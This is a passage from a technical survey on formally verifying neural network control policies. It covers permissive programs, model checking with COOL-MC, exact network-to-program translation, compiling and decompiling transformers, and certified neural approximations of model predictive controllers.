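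Delgrange and colleagues measured losses between 1/5 and 3/5 in most of their experiments on five standard control tasks, so the bound was between about 20 and 59. The true losses may be lower, because their estimate also counts randomness that the model predicts correctly. If the next state is a fair coin toss and the model gives both outcomes a probability of one half, the true loss is zero but the estimate is 1/2. By their formula, estimating the loss to within one percentage point at the confidence level they used takes about 33,000 steps in the environment, and estimating it to within 0.01 percentage points takes about 330 million.

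The guarantee covers the distilled policy when it runs in the real environment, and the paper states that it is "only valid for" that policy. The distilled policy encodes the real state and uses that encoding to choose an action, without involving the original network. The guarantee therefore needs no agreement premise and has no T·e term, but it also doesn't cover the original network. In the experiments, the distilled policy eventually earned about the same return as the original, but the two could still choose different actions.

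The guarantee is also an average over visited states. In a rare state, the gap can be larger by a factor of up to one divided by the share of time the policy spends there. If every 200-step episode begins in the same state, that state makes up 1/200 of the visits, and keeping the gap below 1% there would require a transition loss of about 0.00005%. Discounting weakens the guarantee further. With γ = 0.99, a failure at step 200 counts only 13% as much as an immediate one, so a policy can have a low discounted failure probability and still fail often late in episodes.

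### Later versions of the learned model

In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) changed the training to reduce the transition loss directly. The Wasserstein distance in the title is the least amount of probability, weighted by how far it moves between outcomes, that must be moved to turn one probability distribution into another. Their new version distilled policies up to ten times faster. The table shows the distilled policies they selected for verification, with the bound calculated for γ = 0.99.

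| Task | States in the small model | Upper estimate of the transition loss | Bound on the average gap | Discounted failure probability in the small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 512 | 0.40 | 39.6 | 0.032 |
| Mountain-car | 1,024 | 0.38 | 37.9 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.65 | 64.3 | 0.002 |
| Moon landing | 16,384 | 0.13 | 13.0 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.54 | 53.4 | 0.035 |

The model checker's results are correct for the small models, but a bound of 13 or more places no limit on how far the real failure probabilities could differ from them. The experimenters also compared the return each small model predicted with the return the policy earned in the environment, and found differences of 0.04 to 4.3. With rewards scaled as the theory requires, returns can range from −50 to 50, so the small models appear much more accurate than the bounds guarantee. As in the drone study,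 running the policy gives more convincing evidence than the bounds do.

The 2023 paper also explains why measuring the losses while the original network is in control isn't enough. A model checker needs a policy that can run inside the small model, and the original network can't do that on its own because it needs the full state, which the small model doesn't contain.

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, calls current estimates of the modelling error "conservative and often static". An estimate made before a policy changes may not cover the states the policy visits afterwards. In his example, a delivery robot discovers a rarely used shortcut through a warehouse, and the model predicts the route is safe because it has no data about the forklifts there. He proposes updating the error estimate continuously and marking such routes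 as uncertified until there is enough data. The paper is a research agenda and contains no experiments.

### When the inference holds for every run

The inference becomes valid for every run if the student is permissive, meaning that it gives a set of allowed actions for each state instead of a single one. Let τ(s) be the set of actions that the program allows in state s, and let π(s) be the network's action. The condition is that

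π(s) is in τ(s) for every state s that the network can reach from a permitted start.

Suppose a proof shows that the program is safe whichever allowed actions it takes. Suppose also that the network starts in the same states as the program and, in every state the program can reach, chooses an action the program allows. At each step, the program could then reach the same next state as the network, so every run of the network is also a possible run of the program and is therefore safe. The condition on actions can be checked without knowing in advance which states the network can reach, because it is enough to check the states the program can reach.

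In the corridor, a permissive program could allow either direction in cells 0 to 7 and only a step left in cell 8, so an agent that follows it can never fall into the pit. A network that walks right in cells 0 to 7 and left in cell 8 satisfies the condition and is safe from every start, even though it matches the always-left policy in only one of the nine cells. A network that steps right in cell 8 violates the condition, however rarely it reaches that cell.

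The general notion is simulation, in which one system can match every step of another with a step that ends in a matching state. In the three-state warehouse, suppose the robot crashes only if it speeds on the ramp. The network always drives from the aisle to the ramp and back. The program lets the robot wait in the aisle or drive to the ramp, and once on the ramp, lets it only return to the aisle. The program simulates the network, so "never crashes" carries over from the program to the network.

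The program and the network are not bisimilar, because only the program can wait, so some properties don't transfer. For example, the network always reaches the ramp eventually, but the program might wait in the aisle for ever. A failed proof about the program therefore doesn't show that the network has a fault. If the network sometimes sped on the ramp, the program couldn't match that step, and the program's safety proof would not apply to the network.

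Probabilities and expected returns carry over from the student to the network as ranges. A model checker can compute the best and worst results over all ways of choosing among the allowed actions, and the network's result lies between them.

The same idea can account for differences between the model and the real environment. The wheeled robot's sensor readings change in a nonlinear way that the verifier of Jain and colleagues can't represent. Their model therefore allows a range of next readings that includes the real one, so a policy that is safe in the model is also safe in the environment the model describes. If the model includes everything the environment can do and the program allows everything the network does, a proof that the program never fails needs neither T·e nor m.

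It is hard to find a program that is provably safe and also allows every action the network takes. A program that allows every action in every state meets the second requirement for any network, but it is safe only if no policy could fail. Forbidding more actions makes safety easier to prove, but it also makes the network more likely to take a forbidden action. Checking that the network takes only allowed actions requires reasoning about the network itself, although only for one decision at a time.

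### Building the model from the network itself

If someone has to examine the network anyway, they may not need a student. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that builds the model to be checked by querying the network. Starting from the initial state, the tool queries the network for its action, adds only the states that this action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state until none are left. The result is the exact Markov chain that the network produces in the modelled environment, and the model checker Storm computes the probabilities. This requires no premise that a student agrees with the network, because the chain is built from the network's own actions.

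On a small frozen-lake game in which the agent often slips sideways, the tool found that a trained network falls into the water with 18% probability. In a taxi task, the full environment model has 8,576 states, but the network visits only 252. Larger tasks show the tool's limits, including one in which an agent must avoid two moving obstacles on a grid.

| Grid | States in the network's chain | Time to build | Time to check |
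|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 1,000,000 | 52 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 11 × 11 | 1,771,561 | 65 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 12 × 12 | 2,985,984 | 110 minutes | Failed |

Gross and colleagues ran these tests on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. For the 10 × 10 grid, Storm ran out of memory on the full environment model but could complete the check when the model was restricted to the network's choices.

The tool can also build a permissive policy from the network. Suppose a taxi's fuel gauge can't distinguish between levels 8, 9 and 10. At each of these levels, the permissive policy allows every action the network would choose at any of the three, so it always includes the network's own action. Storm then computes the best and worst results that this policy allows.

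Querying the network in every state requires a finite model with known probabilities. Farooq and Iqbal say the approach can't handle drones that make separate decisions and exchange messages, which is one reason they used trees. The approach also doesn't show that the model matches reality. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, applied the tool to a model of intensive-care treatment built from about 17,000 patient records. The trained policy achieved the highest survival probability possible in the model, a figure that is exact for the model but isn't a prediction for real patients. Further analysis showed that the policy relied mostly on the patient's previous doses and much less on their changing condition, and Gross warns that such a rule could fail outside the training data.

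If there are too many states to list, policy predicate abstraction can still check the network directly. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann introduced the method for networks in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, and Jain and colleagues later adapted it to tree ensembles. As with the ensembles, a solver checks which groups of states the policy can move between. The resulting graph of groups simulates the network because it contains every move the network can make. A safety proof about the graph therefore also holds for the network.

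A path to an unsafe state may be a false alarm, because it can combine moves from different states in the same group. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, by Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, added the step that splits the groups further in such cases.

The method works even with infinitely many states. Jain and colleagues used it to prove one of the wheeled robot's networks safe, and the time needed did not grow with the robot's initial distance from the wall. Where the check on a network ran out of time, a quick proof about its trees does not establish whether the network is safe.

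Until recently, the method could show only whether a failure was possible, so it couldn't prove that the chance of failure was below a limit such as the drones' 1%. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extended it to probabilities. The paper's algorithm decides whether a network's chance of reaching an unsafe state is below a chosen limit, and repeated runs give upper and lower bounds on that chance. In experiments, it produced informative bounds on problems where standard probabilistic model checkers were ineffective.

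## Exact translation between networks and programs

Two policies are input-output equivalent on a set of inputs if they give the same output for every input in the set. The outputs are actions, and the inputs are states for a policy without memory or whole sequences of observations for a policy with memory. If one policy picks its actions at random, the other must pick each action with the same probability as the first.

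If the set contains every possible input, all properties of behaviour carry over in both directions, including expected return, failure probability, safety, reaching a goal, stability and robustness. The disagreement rate e is zero on any sample of states, so the T·e term drops out of the argument from a verified program back to its network, but the gap between the model and the real environment remains.

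An exact translation can change a program's size, running time, readability and method of computation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents six programs that decide whether a list of n numbers contains each number from 1 to n exactly once. Four of them sort the list and compare it with 1, 2, …, n or the reverse, and the other two look for duplicates. The two methods always agree on lists that contain only numbers from 1 to n. But on the list 1, 2, 4, sorting gives the correct answer "no", while looking for duplicates gives "yes". Equivalence on one set of inputs therefore doesn't guarantee equivalence on others.

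### ReLU networks as nested conditions

A network of ReLU units is already a program made of nested conditions. Take a network with inputs x and y and two hidden units,

h₁ = max(0, x + y) and h₂ = max(0, y − 1),

whose output is z = h₁ − 2h₂ − 1. The policy pushes left if z is positive and right otherwise. Each unit is either active or zero, which gives four cases.

| x + y | y | Formula for z | Action |
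|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0 | At most 1 | −1 | Right |
| At most 0 | Above 1 | 1 − 2y | Right |
| Above 0 | At most 1 | x + y − 1 | Left if x + y > 1, otherwise right |
| Above 0 | Above 1 | x − y + 1 | Left if y < x + 1, otherwise right |

The first two cases lead to the same action, so the whole network is equivalent to this program:

1. If x + y ≤ 0, push right.
2. Otherwise, if y ≤ 1, push left when x + y > 1 and right when it isn't.
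3. Otherwise, push left when y < x + 1 and right when it isn't.

Orfanos and Lelis (2023), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, give an algorithm that translates any fully connected ReLU network into a program, and prove that the two are equivalent. The algorithm works through the network one unit at a time. Once the program has determined which earlier units are active, the next unit's input is a linear function of the state, so the program can check whether that unit is active by comparing a weighted sum with a threshold. The resulting program is a decision tree with slanted boundaries.

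A network with n units gives a tree of depth n with up to 2ⁿ paths, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for 64 units. Many of these paths can't occur because their conditions contradict each other. A single layer of 64 units can cut a state space with two variables into at most 2,081 regions, and one with four variables into at most 679,121. Each further layer can cut every region again.

Orfanos and Lelis keep the tree small by training a small policy network from the start. A second network, which estimates values during training, can be large because it isn't part of the final policy. On several control problems, the resulting programs were at least competitive with those from methods that search for programs, and often far better.

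Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, translate a network into a tree, adding a test only if both outcomes are possible for the states that reach that point. They report that the number of nodes grows polynomially with the width of the widest hidden layer, whereas earlier exact translations grew exponentially in the worst case. Verifying the tree was up to 21 times faster than verifying the network on mountain-car, and up to twice as fast on cart-pole. They suggest verifying the tree and running the network, which is sound because the two are equivalent.

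### Having a program and being able to check it

Exact translation always produces a program, but the program may be too large to check because it contains the same cases that made the network hard to verify. Translation can even make verification harder, because solvers such as Reluplex split a problem into cases only when necessary, while an explicit tree lists all of them.

One way around this is to shrink the network first. Dey, Gangopadhyay and colleagues (*MAGNets*, 2024) note that verification tools at the time rarely handled networks with more than 300 to 400 units. They trained groups of tiny networks, each with at most 16 units, to reproduce the values in a late layer of a large policy network. A short list of linear formulas turns those values into a score for each action.

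On cart-pole, two networks of four units each replaced a 64-unit policy network and matched its score of 500 points, the maximum. The eight units allow at most 256 combinations. A single network of the same small size, trained with DAgger, scored 97 points. Most of the groups of small networks came within about 5% of the original policy's return, but the group for Acrobot did about 25% worse.

Only the translation between the tiny networks and the program is exact, so a proof about the program applies to those networks but not to the policy they learned from.

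### Compiling programs into transformers

Translation in the other direction starts from a program and computes weights that carry it out, without training. Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, such as words or characters. Its attention layers move information between positions in the sequence, and its MLP layers transform the information at each position separately.

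RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) is a programming language with operations that match these layers. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position. A select operation compares pairs of positions and marks those that meet a condition, and an aggregate operation averages the values at the marked positions. To compute what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x, a program writes 1 at each x and 0 elsewhere, selects all positions up to the current one, and averages. For the input "xacx", the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

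Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, introduced a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph, with one node for each operation.
2. Work out which values each operation could produce.
3. Translate elementwise operations into MLP blocks, and select and aggregate operations into attention blocks.
4. Assign the blocks to layers, so that each one comes after the blocks it depends on.
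5. Give each variable its own separate dimensions in the network's internal memory.
6. Combine the blocks into ordinary weight matrices.

The compiled network computes the program's function by construction, so nobody has to measure how closely the network and the program agree. The location of every variable inside the network is also known. Lindner and colleagues built Tracr for this reason, so that researchers could test interpretability tools on networks whose workings they already know.

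The equivalence holds only for a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length. Tracr turns operations on a finite set of categories into exact lookup tables, but it approximates functions of numbers with straight-line segments. In theory, attention weights are never exactly zero, so positions that the program does not use still have a tiny influence. The compiled transformers also leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that standard transformers include.

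### What retraining and rounding change

Compiled networks are wasteful because they give every variable its own dimensions. Lindner and colleagues used training to compress them into fewer dimensions while penalising changes in each layer's output. The network that computes the fraction of x tokens performed about as well with 6 dimensions as with its original 14.

A network that sorts numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy after compression, but its layer outputs had a similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals, where 1 means identical direction. The compiled network used a separate dimension for each position a token could move to, while the compressed network seems to have learned to store the position as a single number. After training changes the weights, the evidence that the network still computes the program is a test score, and the compiler's description of how the network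 works may be wrong.

Rounding can break equivalence even without retraining. Proofs of equivalence usually assume exact real numbers, but computers round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A network and its equivalent tree add terms in different orders, so they can choose different actions in states very close to a decision boundary.

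The effect grows with coarser number formats. Many large networks use bf16, a 16-bit format that can represent every whole number up to 256 but not 257. *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026) rewrites existing transformers in an algebraically equivalent form. In 64-bit arithmetic, a rewritten image classifier's outputs matched the original's to within 6 × 10⁻⁸ on 16 test images. The larger differences in normal use came entirely from bf16 weights and arithmetic.

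Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, compiled circuits for six-digit arithmetic into two pretrained language models and tested each on 1,200 problems. With bf16, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B answered 99.17% of the problems correctly and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B answered all of them correctly. With the circuits in 32-bit arithmetic, both models answered every problem correctly.

Qwen scored perfectly in both 32-bit and bf16 arithmetic, but only the 32-bit carries are proven correct. To carry a digit correctly, the circuit must keep the error in an intermediate value below 0.5. Sah proves that the error stays below 0.15 in 32-bit arithmetic for values up to 81. In bf16, the worst-case bound exceeds 0.5 for values above 28 and reaches 1.43 at 81, so the only evidence that the carries are correct is that the tests found no mistakes.

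Designers can also choose calculations that never need rounding. A sum of at most 256 terms, each equal to −1, 0 or 1, is always exact in bf16. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) embeds a trained network in a larger language model. It keeps the embedded calculations exact by limiting the width of each layer and the number of inputs per unit.

Software that implements a proven construction can still contain bugs. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that transformers can imitate Turing machines, which are idealised general-purpose computers, and includes a compiler that builds such transformers. The proof covers the construction but not the compiler, which was instead checked on random Turing machines.

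### Decompiling trained transformers

Recovering a program from a transformer is easier if Tracr produced it. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) used Tracr to generate many pairs of programs and weights, then trained another network to predict the program from the weights. The predicted program may be wrong, so it needs to be checked separately. Ordinary training also produces less tidy weights than Tracr does.

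In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) study normally trained transformers of the same type as GPT-2. They translate them into D-RASP, a version of RASP that uses the same weighted averages as real attention layers. They prove that a transformer has an exactly equivalent D-RASP program if its layer normalisation is linear.

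Layer normalisation subtracts the average of the values at a position and divides by their spread. The division isn't linear because the spread depends on the input. If a fixed factor can replace the spread, information moves between layers only through fixed matrices and attention averages. The translation can then multiply out the matrices and create a separate variable for every path through the network.

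The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. By Huang and colleagues' count, each layer with four attention heads multiplies the number of variables by ten, from 2 at the input to 20,000 after four layers. For finding the most frequent character in a string, the program grows from 56 lines for a one-layer transformer to 16,201,616 lines for a four-layer transformer.

The second stage prunes the program by removing inputs that have little effect on the answer and, where possible, replacing matrices with simple operations such as "find the same token". In practice, the software prunes in steps to avoid writing out the full program. The one-layer and four-layer transformers end up as the same three-line program, which counts how often each character occurs and picks the most frequent.

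This process does not guarantee equivalence, because Huang and colleagues count a program as faithful if it gives the same answer as the transformer on at least 90% of random test inputs. They apply the same threshold when they replace layer normalisation with a fixed factor, so the program may already differ from the trained network before any pruning. The theorem establishes exact equivalence only for the step that rewrites the modified network as a program.

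They trained small transformers on sequences of up to 50 tokens and tested them on sequences of up to 150.

| Type of task | Did the best model handle longer inputs? | Tasks | Successfully decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and counting | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithms | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as balanced brackets | Yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages | No | 3 | 0 |

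The method failed on three algorithmic tasks: binary addition, copying strings with repeated symbols, and deciding whether a string has an even number of ones. Success also depended on the individual network. For balanced brackets, the method worked on the models for nesting depths of 2, 4 and 12 but not 3.

Huang and colleagues conclude that transformers that handle longer inputs often contain a simple program, but they found exceptions when they trained ten models per task with different random seeds. On one copying task, all ten models handled longer inputs but only seven could be decompiled. On another task, two models could be decompiled although none of the ten handled longer inputs.

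Huang and colleagues also tried to decompile six models that were nearly perfect on short inputs but failed on long ones, requiring the program to match the model only on short inputs. This worked for three of the six. A network can therefore be nearly perfect on a set of inputs and still not decompile into a short program for that set. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be written as a simple RASP program, although parts of one might be.

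### Programs from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, after each item. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, introduced MIPS, an early automatic method for turning such networks into Python code. It has four stages:

1. Search for the smallest network that solves the task with perfect test accuracy.
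2. Simplify its weights, for example by rounding those within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Group the hidden states into clusters and treat each cluster as a combination of bits or whole numbers, which turns the network into a finite-state machine.
4. Find short formulas for how the machine changes state and what it outputs.

In a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states form four clusters, one for each combination of output bit and carry bit, so the formulas only have to relate a few bits to each other.

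MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had already excluded every task that their networks failed to learn, so a perfectly accurate network existed for each of the 30 tasks that MIPS failed. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model when it was tested in January 2024, solved 30 tasks from examples but failed 13 that MIPS solved. This comparison is now mainly of historical interest.

A task counted as solved if the Python program had 100% accuracy in testing, which doesn't prove equivalence. Pairs of ten-bit lists give only about a million possible inputs, so someone could check them all. That would prove equivalence for lists of that length but not for longer ones.

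Researchers later turned to transformers, decompiling ordinary ones and designing others to be easy to convert into programs. Huang and colleagues cite examples of the second kind from 2023, 2025 and 2026 that restrict attention and internal values to discrete choices during training. This approach doesn't help with a network already trained in the usual way.

### Learning an automaton by queries

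A deterministic finite automaton has a finite number of states and moves between them as it reads symbols. It accepts a string if it finishes in an accepting state. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) extract such an automaton from a recurrent network that accepts or rejects strings. They use L*, Dana Angluin's algorithm, which learns from two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the network accepts a given string. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton matches the network on all strings and, if it doesn't, returns a string on which they differ.

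Suppose a network accepts strings of the letter a whose length is a multiple of three. L* proceeds as follows:

1. It learns from membership queries that the network accepts the empty string and rejects "a" and "aa". Nothing yet separates the last two, so it assigns them to the same state and proposes an automaton that accepts only the empty string.
2. The equivalence query returns the counterexample "aaa", which the network accepts.
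3. L* finds that adding one more letter to "a" and "aa" leads to different answers, so they need separate states. The new automaton has three states and is correct.

L* returns the smallest automaton equivalent to the network, provided that one exists and every equivalence query is answered correctly. A membership query is easy to answer by running the network on the string, but an equivalence query is hard because it covers infinitely many strings.

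Weiss and colleagues answer L*'s equivalence queries approximately. They divide the network's hidden states into a finite number of regions, treat the regions as the states of a second automaton, and compare it with the automaton L* proposes. If the two differ on a string, running the network on that string shows which is wrong. If the proposed automaton is wrong, the string serves as a counterexample for L*; otherwise, the regions are too coarse and need splitting.

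Every counterexample found this way is genuine. But if the comparison finds no difference, the automaton and the network may still differ, because two hidden states in the same region may lead to different answers on some longer string.

Later methods replace this comparison with random sampling, which gives a statistical guarantee. To show with confidence 1 − δ that the disagreement rate is at most ε, the i-th equivalence query needs

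(ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2) / ε

random strings without a disagreement. The term with i makes later queries stricter, so that the chance of error over all the queries together stays below δ. For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the first query needs 369 strings and the tenth needs 993. This falls short of equivalence, and it says little about strings much longer than the samples.

### Proving equivalence on a region

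No sample can cover a continuous state space, so equivalence checkers reason about whole regions of inputs at once.

Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, compare a network with a pruned and possibly retrained copy. Bounding each network's output separately gives an imprecise bound on their difference, because it ignores that both networks receive the same input. If one network computes 0.50x and the other 0.49x, for x between −1 and 1, separate bounds allow a difference of up to 0.99. Differential verification tracks the difference itself, 0.01x, and obtains a bound of 0.01. The technique relies on matching units in the two networks, so it suits a network and its pruned copy better than a network and an unrelated program.

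Two networks with nearly equal outputs can still choose different actions. If their scores differ by at most ε, the networks choose the same action wherever the best action leads by more than 2ε. Near a decision boundary, where the top two scores are almost equal, a tiny difference can change the choice, so a retrained network will rarely match the original throughout a region that includes a boundary.

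Teuber and colleagues therefore propose a property that requires the same answer only where the original network is confident enough. This property can cover large parts of the input space instead of small neighbourhoods around chosen points. But a policy's run may pass through states where the network is not confident enough, so this property alone doesn't preserve a guarantee about every run.

A network verifier can compare a network with a decision tree one leaf at a time. Each leaf has a single action, so it only has to prove that the network chooses that action throughout the leaf's box. The Atari Pong tree with 769 nodes would need 385 such proofs. Each proof can be slow for a large network, and it fails if the network's decision boundary crosses the box even slightly.

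Dey and colleagues used a related method on their mountain-car policy. They divided the state space into 252 rectangles and used the verifier Sherlock to compute which actions the tiny networks could take in each. Most rectangles had one possible action, and a few had several. Splitting a rectangle can reduce the number of possible actions, except along a slanted boundary.

A safety proof doesn't require an exact match, however. A table that lists every action the policy might take in each rectangle is a permissive program, so a proof that the table is safe also covers the policy. As with rule lists, the number of rectangles grows exponentially with the number of variables.

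## Neural networks that imitate a verified controller

A controller that has been proved safe is sometimes too slow, or needs too much memory, for the hardware it has to run on. Engineers can train a neural network to imitate the controller and run the network instead, but the proof covers only the original controller. The network can inherit the guarantee if the controller would stay safe with errors in its actions up to some bound, and the network's actions never differ from the controller's by more than that bound. Alternatively, engineers can re-verify, which means proving the safety property for the network itself.

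The error margin of the teacher's guarantee is the largest error the network can make in imitating the teacher without breaking the guarantee. A network that stays within this margin in every state can preserve claims about every starting state. A high agreement rate is not enough for this, because the network may still make large errors in some states.

### Model predictive control

The usual teacher is model predictive control (MPC). At each step, the controller uses a model of the system to search over sequences of actions for a fixed number of future steps, called the horizon. It picks the sequence that minimizes an objective function while keeping all predicted states and actions within their limits. It then carries out only the first action, measures the new state and plans again.

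A plan that is safe for ten steps could still end in a state from which every further plan breaks a limit. The last predicted state must therefore lie in a terminal region around the target, where a simple backup controller can keep the system within its limits forever. If a valid plan exists now, another will exist at the next step, because the controller can drop the action it just took and add one of the backup controller's actions at the end. This property, called recursive feasibility, keeps the system safe for runs of any length. Stability proofs typically use the cost of the best plan as a Lyapunov function.

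MPC is slow because it solves an optimisation problem at every step. For linear systems with quadratic costs, engineers can solve the problem in advance and store the result as a list of regions with a linear formula for each. But Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) point out in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* that the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of constraints. A neural network computes an action in a short, fixed time, regardless of how many samples it was trained on.

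### Why a small action error is harmless

*Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues, 2018) treats the network's error as a disturbance. If the network's action never differs from the teacher's by more than ε, the system behaves as if the teacher were in control and its actions were disturbed by up to ε. Engineers already know how to design model predictive controllers that withstand disturbances of a chosen size, so they can choose ε first and design the teacher to tolerate it. The resulting proof covers any policy whose actions stay within ε of the teacher's, which in effect makes the teacher a permissive policy.

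The designer needs to know how far the nudges can push the system away from its plan. This depends on two Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. If two actions differ by some amount, the next states differ by at most Lu times that amount. If two states differ and the action is the same, the next states differ by at most L times as much. The argument then has four steps:

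1. An action error of at most ε shifts the next state by at most Lu·ε.
2. At each later step, the existing shift can grow by a factor of L, and a new error adds up to Lu·ε. After n steps, the total shift is at most (1 + L + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)·Lu·ε, which equals (Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1) · Lu·ε when L isn't 1.
3. The designer tightens the limits on the n-th predicted state by this amount, and the limits on actions by ε. If the plan obeys the tightened limits, the real system obeys the original ones.
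4. The designer also checks that the terminal region leaves enough room for the shift, so that a valid plan still exists at the next step.

With L = 1.1, Lu = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the shift after ten steps is at most 0.08. If a state variable may range from 0 to 1, its tenth predicted value must stay between 0.08 and 0.92. With L = 1.5, the shift can reach 0.57. Tightening both ends of the range by 0.57 leaves no allowed values, so the method cannot find a valid plan.

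A longer horizon has the same effect as a larger L. In a drone example by Alsmeier and colleagues, L is only 1.05, but with a horizon of 30 steps the tightening removes 31% of the permitted altitude range and 37% of the permitted speed range.

Hertneck and colleagues needed a horizon of 180 steps for a chemical reactor. They assumed that a feedback controller can pull two nearby runs back together, so the total shift levels off instead of growing out of control. Their formula shrinks the limits on the last predicted states by about 27%. They calculated that an earlier method, which tightened the limits using a Lipschitz constant, would have tolerated an action error of at most 10⁻⁴¹ on the same reactor, too small for any training to achieve.

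The inherited stability guarantee is weaker than the teacher's. The network's error may not vanish near the target, so the proof shows only that the system ends up in some region around the target, and a larger margin makes this region larger. If the region fits inside the terminal region, engineers can switch to the backup controller once the system is there, which brings it to the target itself.

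### Testing the margin on sampled runs

The argument works only if the network's error stays within the margin. Training doesn't ensure that, so Hertneck and colleagues check it statistically. For each run, they pick a random starting state, let the network control the simulated reactor until it reaches the terminal region, and compute the teacher's action in every state along the way. The run passes if the network's action never differs from the teacher's by more than the margin.

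The reactor has two state variables, temperature and concentration, and the action is the flow of coolant, between 0 and 2. The margin was 0.0051, or about 0.26% of that range. The network learned from 1.6 million samples and passed on 99.87% of 34,980 test runs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, converts a pass rate on p independent runs into a guarantee by subtracting

√(ln(2/δ) / (2p)),

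where 1 − δ is the confidence level. For 99% confidence this is 0.87 percentage points. The network therefore stays within the margin, and is safe and stable, from at least 99% of starting states drawn from the same distribution.

The network exceeded the margin somewhere in about 45 of the test runs, so the proof doesn't extend to every start. Those runs may still have been safe, because exceeding the margin invalidates the proof but doesn't necessarily cause an accident. In a simulation without other disturbances, engineers could also check directly whether each run stays within its limits and reaches the terminal region, and the same formula would apply. The margin adds an explanation of why the runs are safe and a target for training.

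### Covering the state space

Alsmeier and colleagues replace the test runs with an argument that covers the states between the samples. Take any state x, and let d be its distance from the nearest training sample. Moving from x to the sample changes the teacher's action by at most the teacher's Lipschitz constant times d. At the sample, the network's action differs from the teacher's by at most the training error. Moving back to x changes the network's action by at most the network's Lipschitz constant times d. The total error at x is therefore within the margin if

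d ≤ (margin − training error) / (teacher's constant + network's constant).

With a margin of 0.05, a training error of 0.01 and constants that add up to 8, every state must lie within 0.04/8 = 0.005 of a sample. If four state variables each range from 0 to 1, and distance means the largest difference in any one variable, a grid needs 100 points per variable, or 10⁸ in total. With ordinary straight-line distance, it needs 1.6 × 10⁹. A grid over six variables needs at least 10¹² points. The teacher must solve its optimisation problem at each point, but this doesn't slow down the finished network.

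The main experiment also used a simulated reactor, this one with four chemical concentrations as state variables. The action was the concentration of one ingredient in the feed, between 1.0 and 1.5, and the horizon was ten steps.

| | Hertneck and colleagues | Alsmeier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 4 |
| Margin, as a share of the action range | 0.26% | 10% |
| Training samples | 1.6 million | 6.4 million |
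| Evidence that the margin holds | 34,980 test runs | Spacing of samples and Lipschitz constants |
| Starts covered | At least 99%, with 99% confidence | All but exceptional ones, if the theorem's conditions hold |
| Average time per action, teacher | 710 ms | 20.7 ms |
| Average time per action, network | 3 ms | 0.59 ms |

In the second experiment, the required distance to the nearest sample was 0.006. After training, the largest error on the samples was 0.0014. The experimenters ran the network from 100 new starting states for 160 steps each. The largest error across these 16,000 states was 0.00086, about 58 times smaller than the margin, and no run broke a limit.

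### Conditions that the experiment could only estimate

The theorem is deterministic, but some of its inputs were estimates. Alsmeier and colleagues measured the slope of the teacher's actions at 10,000 points and took the result, 3.15, as its Lipschitz constant. If the slope is steeper somewhere between those points, the samples may be too far apart. The network's constant is more certain because the product of its weight matrices' norms is a proven upper bound, which training kept below 3.5. They also used a grid to estimate the set of states from which a valid plan exists.

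A harder problem is that the teacher's formula changes whenever a different set of limits starts to constrain the plan, and its action can change abruptly when that happens. The theorem therefore requires a sample that is close to the state and in the same region, meaning the teacher uses the same formula for both. These regions can have any shape, so no fixed spacing between samples guarantees such a sample. Alsmeier and colleagues describe the spacing as a tuning parameter that engineers have to choose heuristically.

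The guarantee needs another assumption at the boundaries. If random noise with a continuous distribution acts on the system, and the set of badly behaved states has zero volume, a run hits one of them with probability zero. The guarantee then holds with probability 1, which is slightly weaker than holding for every possible run.

The measured error was so far below the margin that moderate mistakes in these estimates probably would not have mattered for this reactor. This evidence from simulation is a reason to trust the network, but a full proof would need a proven bound on the teacher's slope and a check that each region contains enough samples.

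### Why discrete actions have no margin

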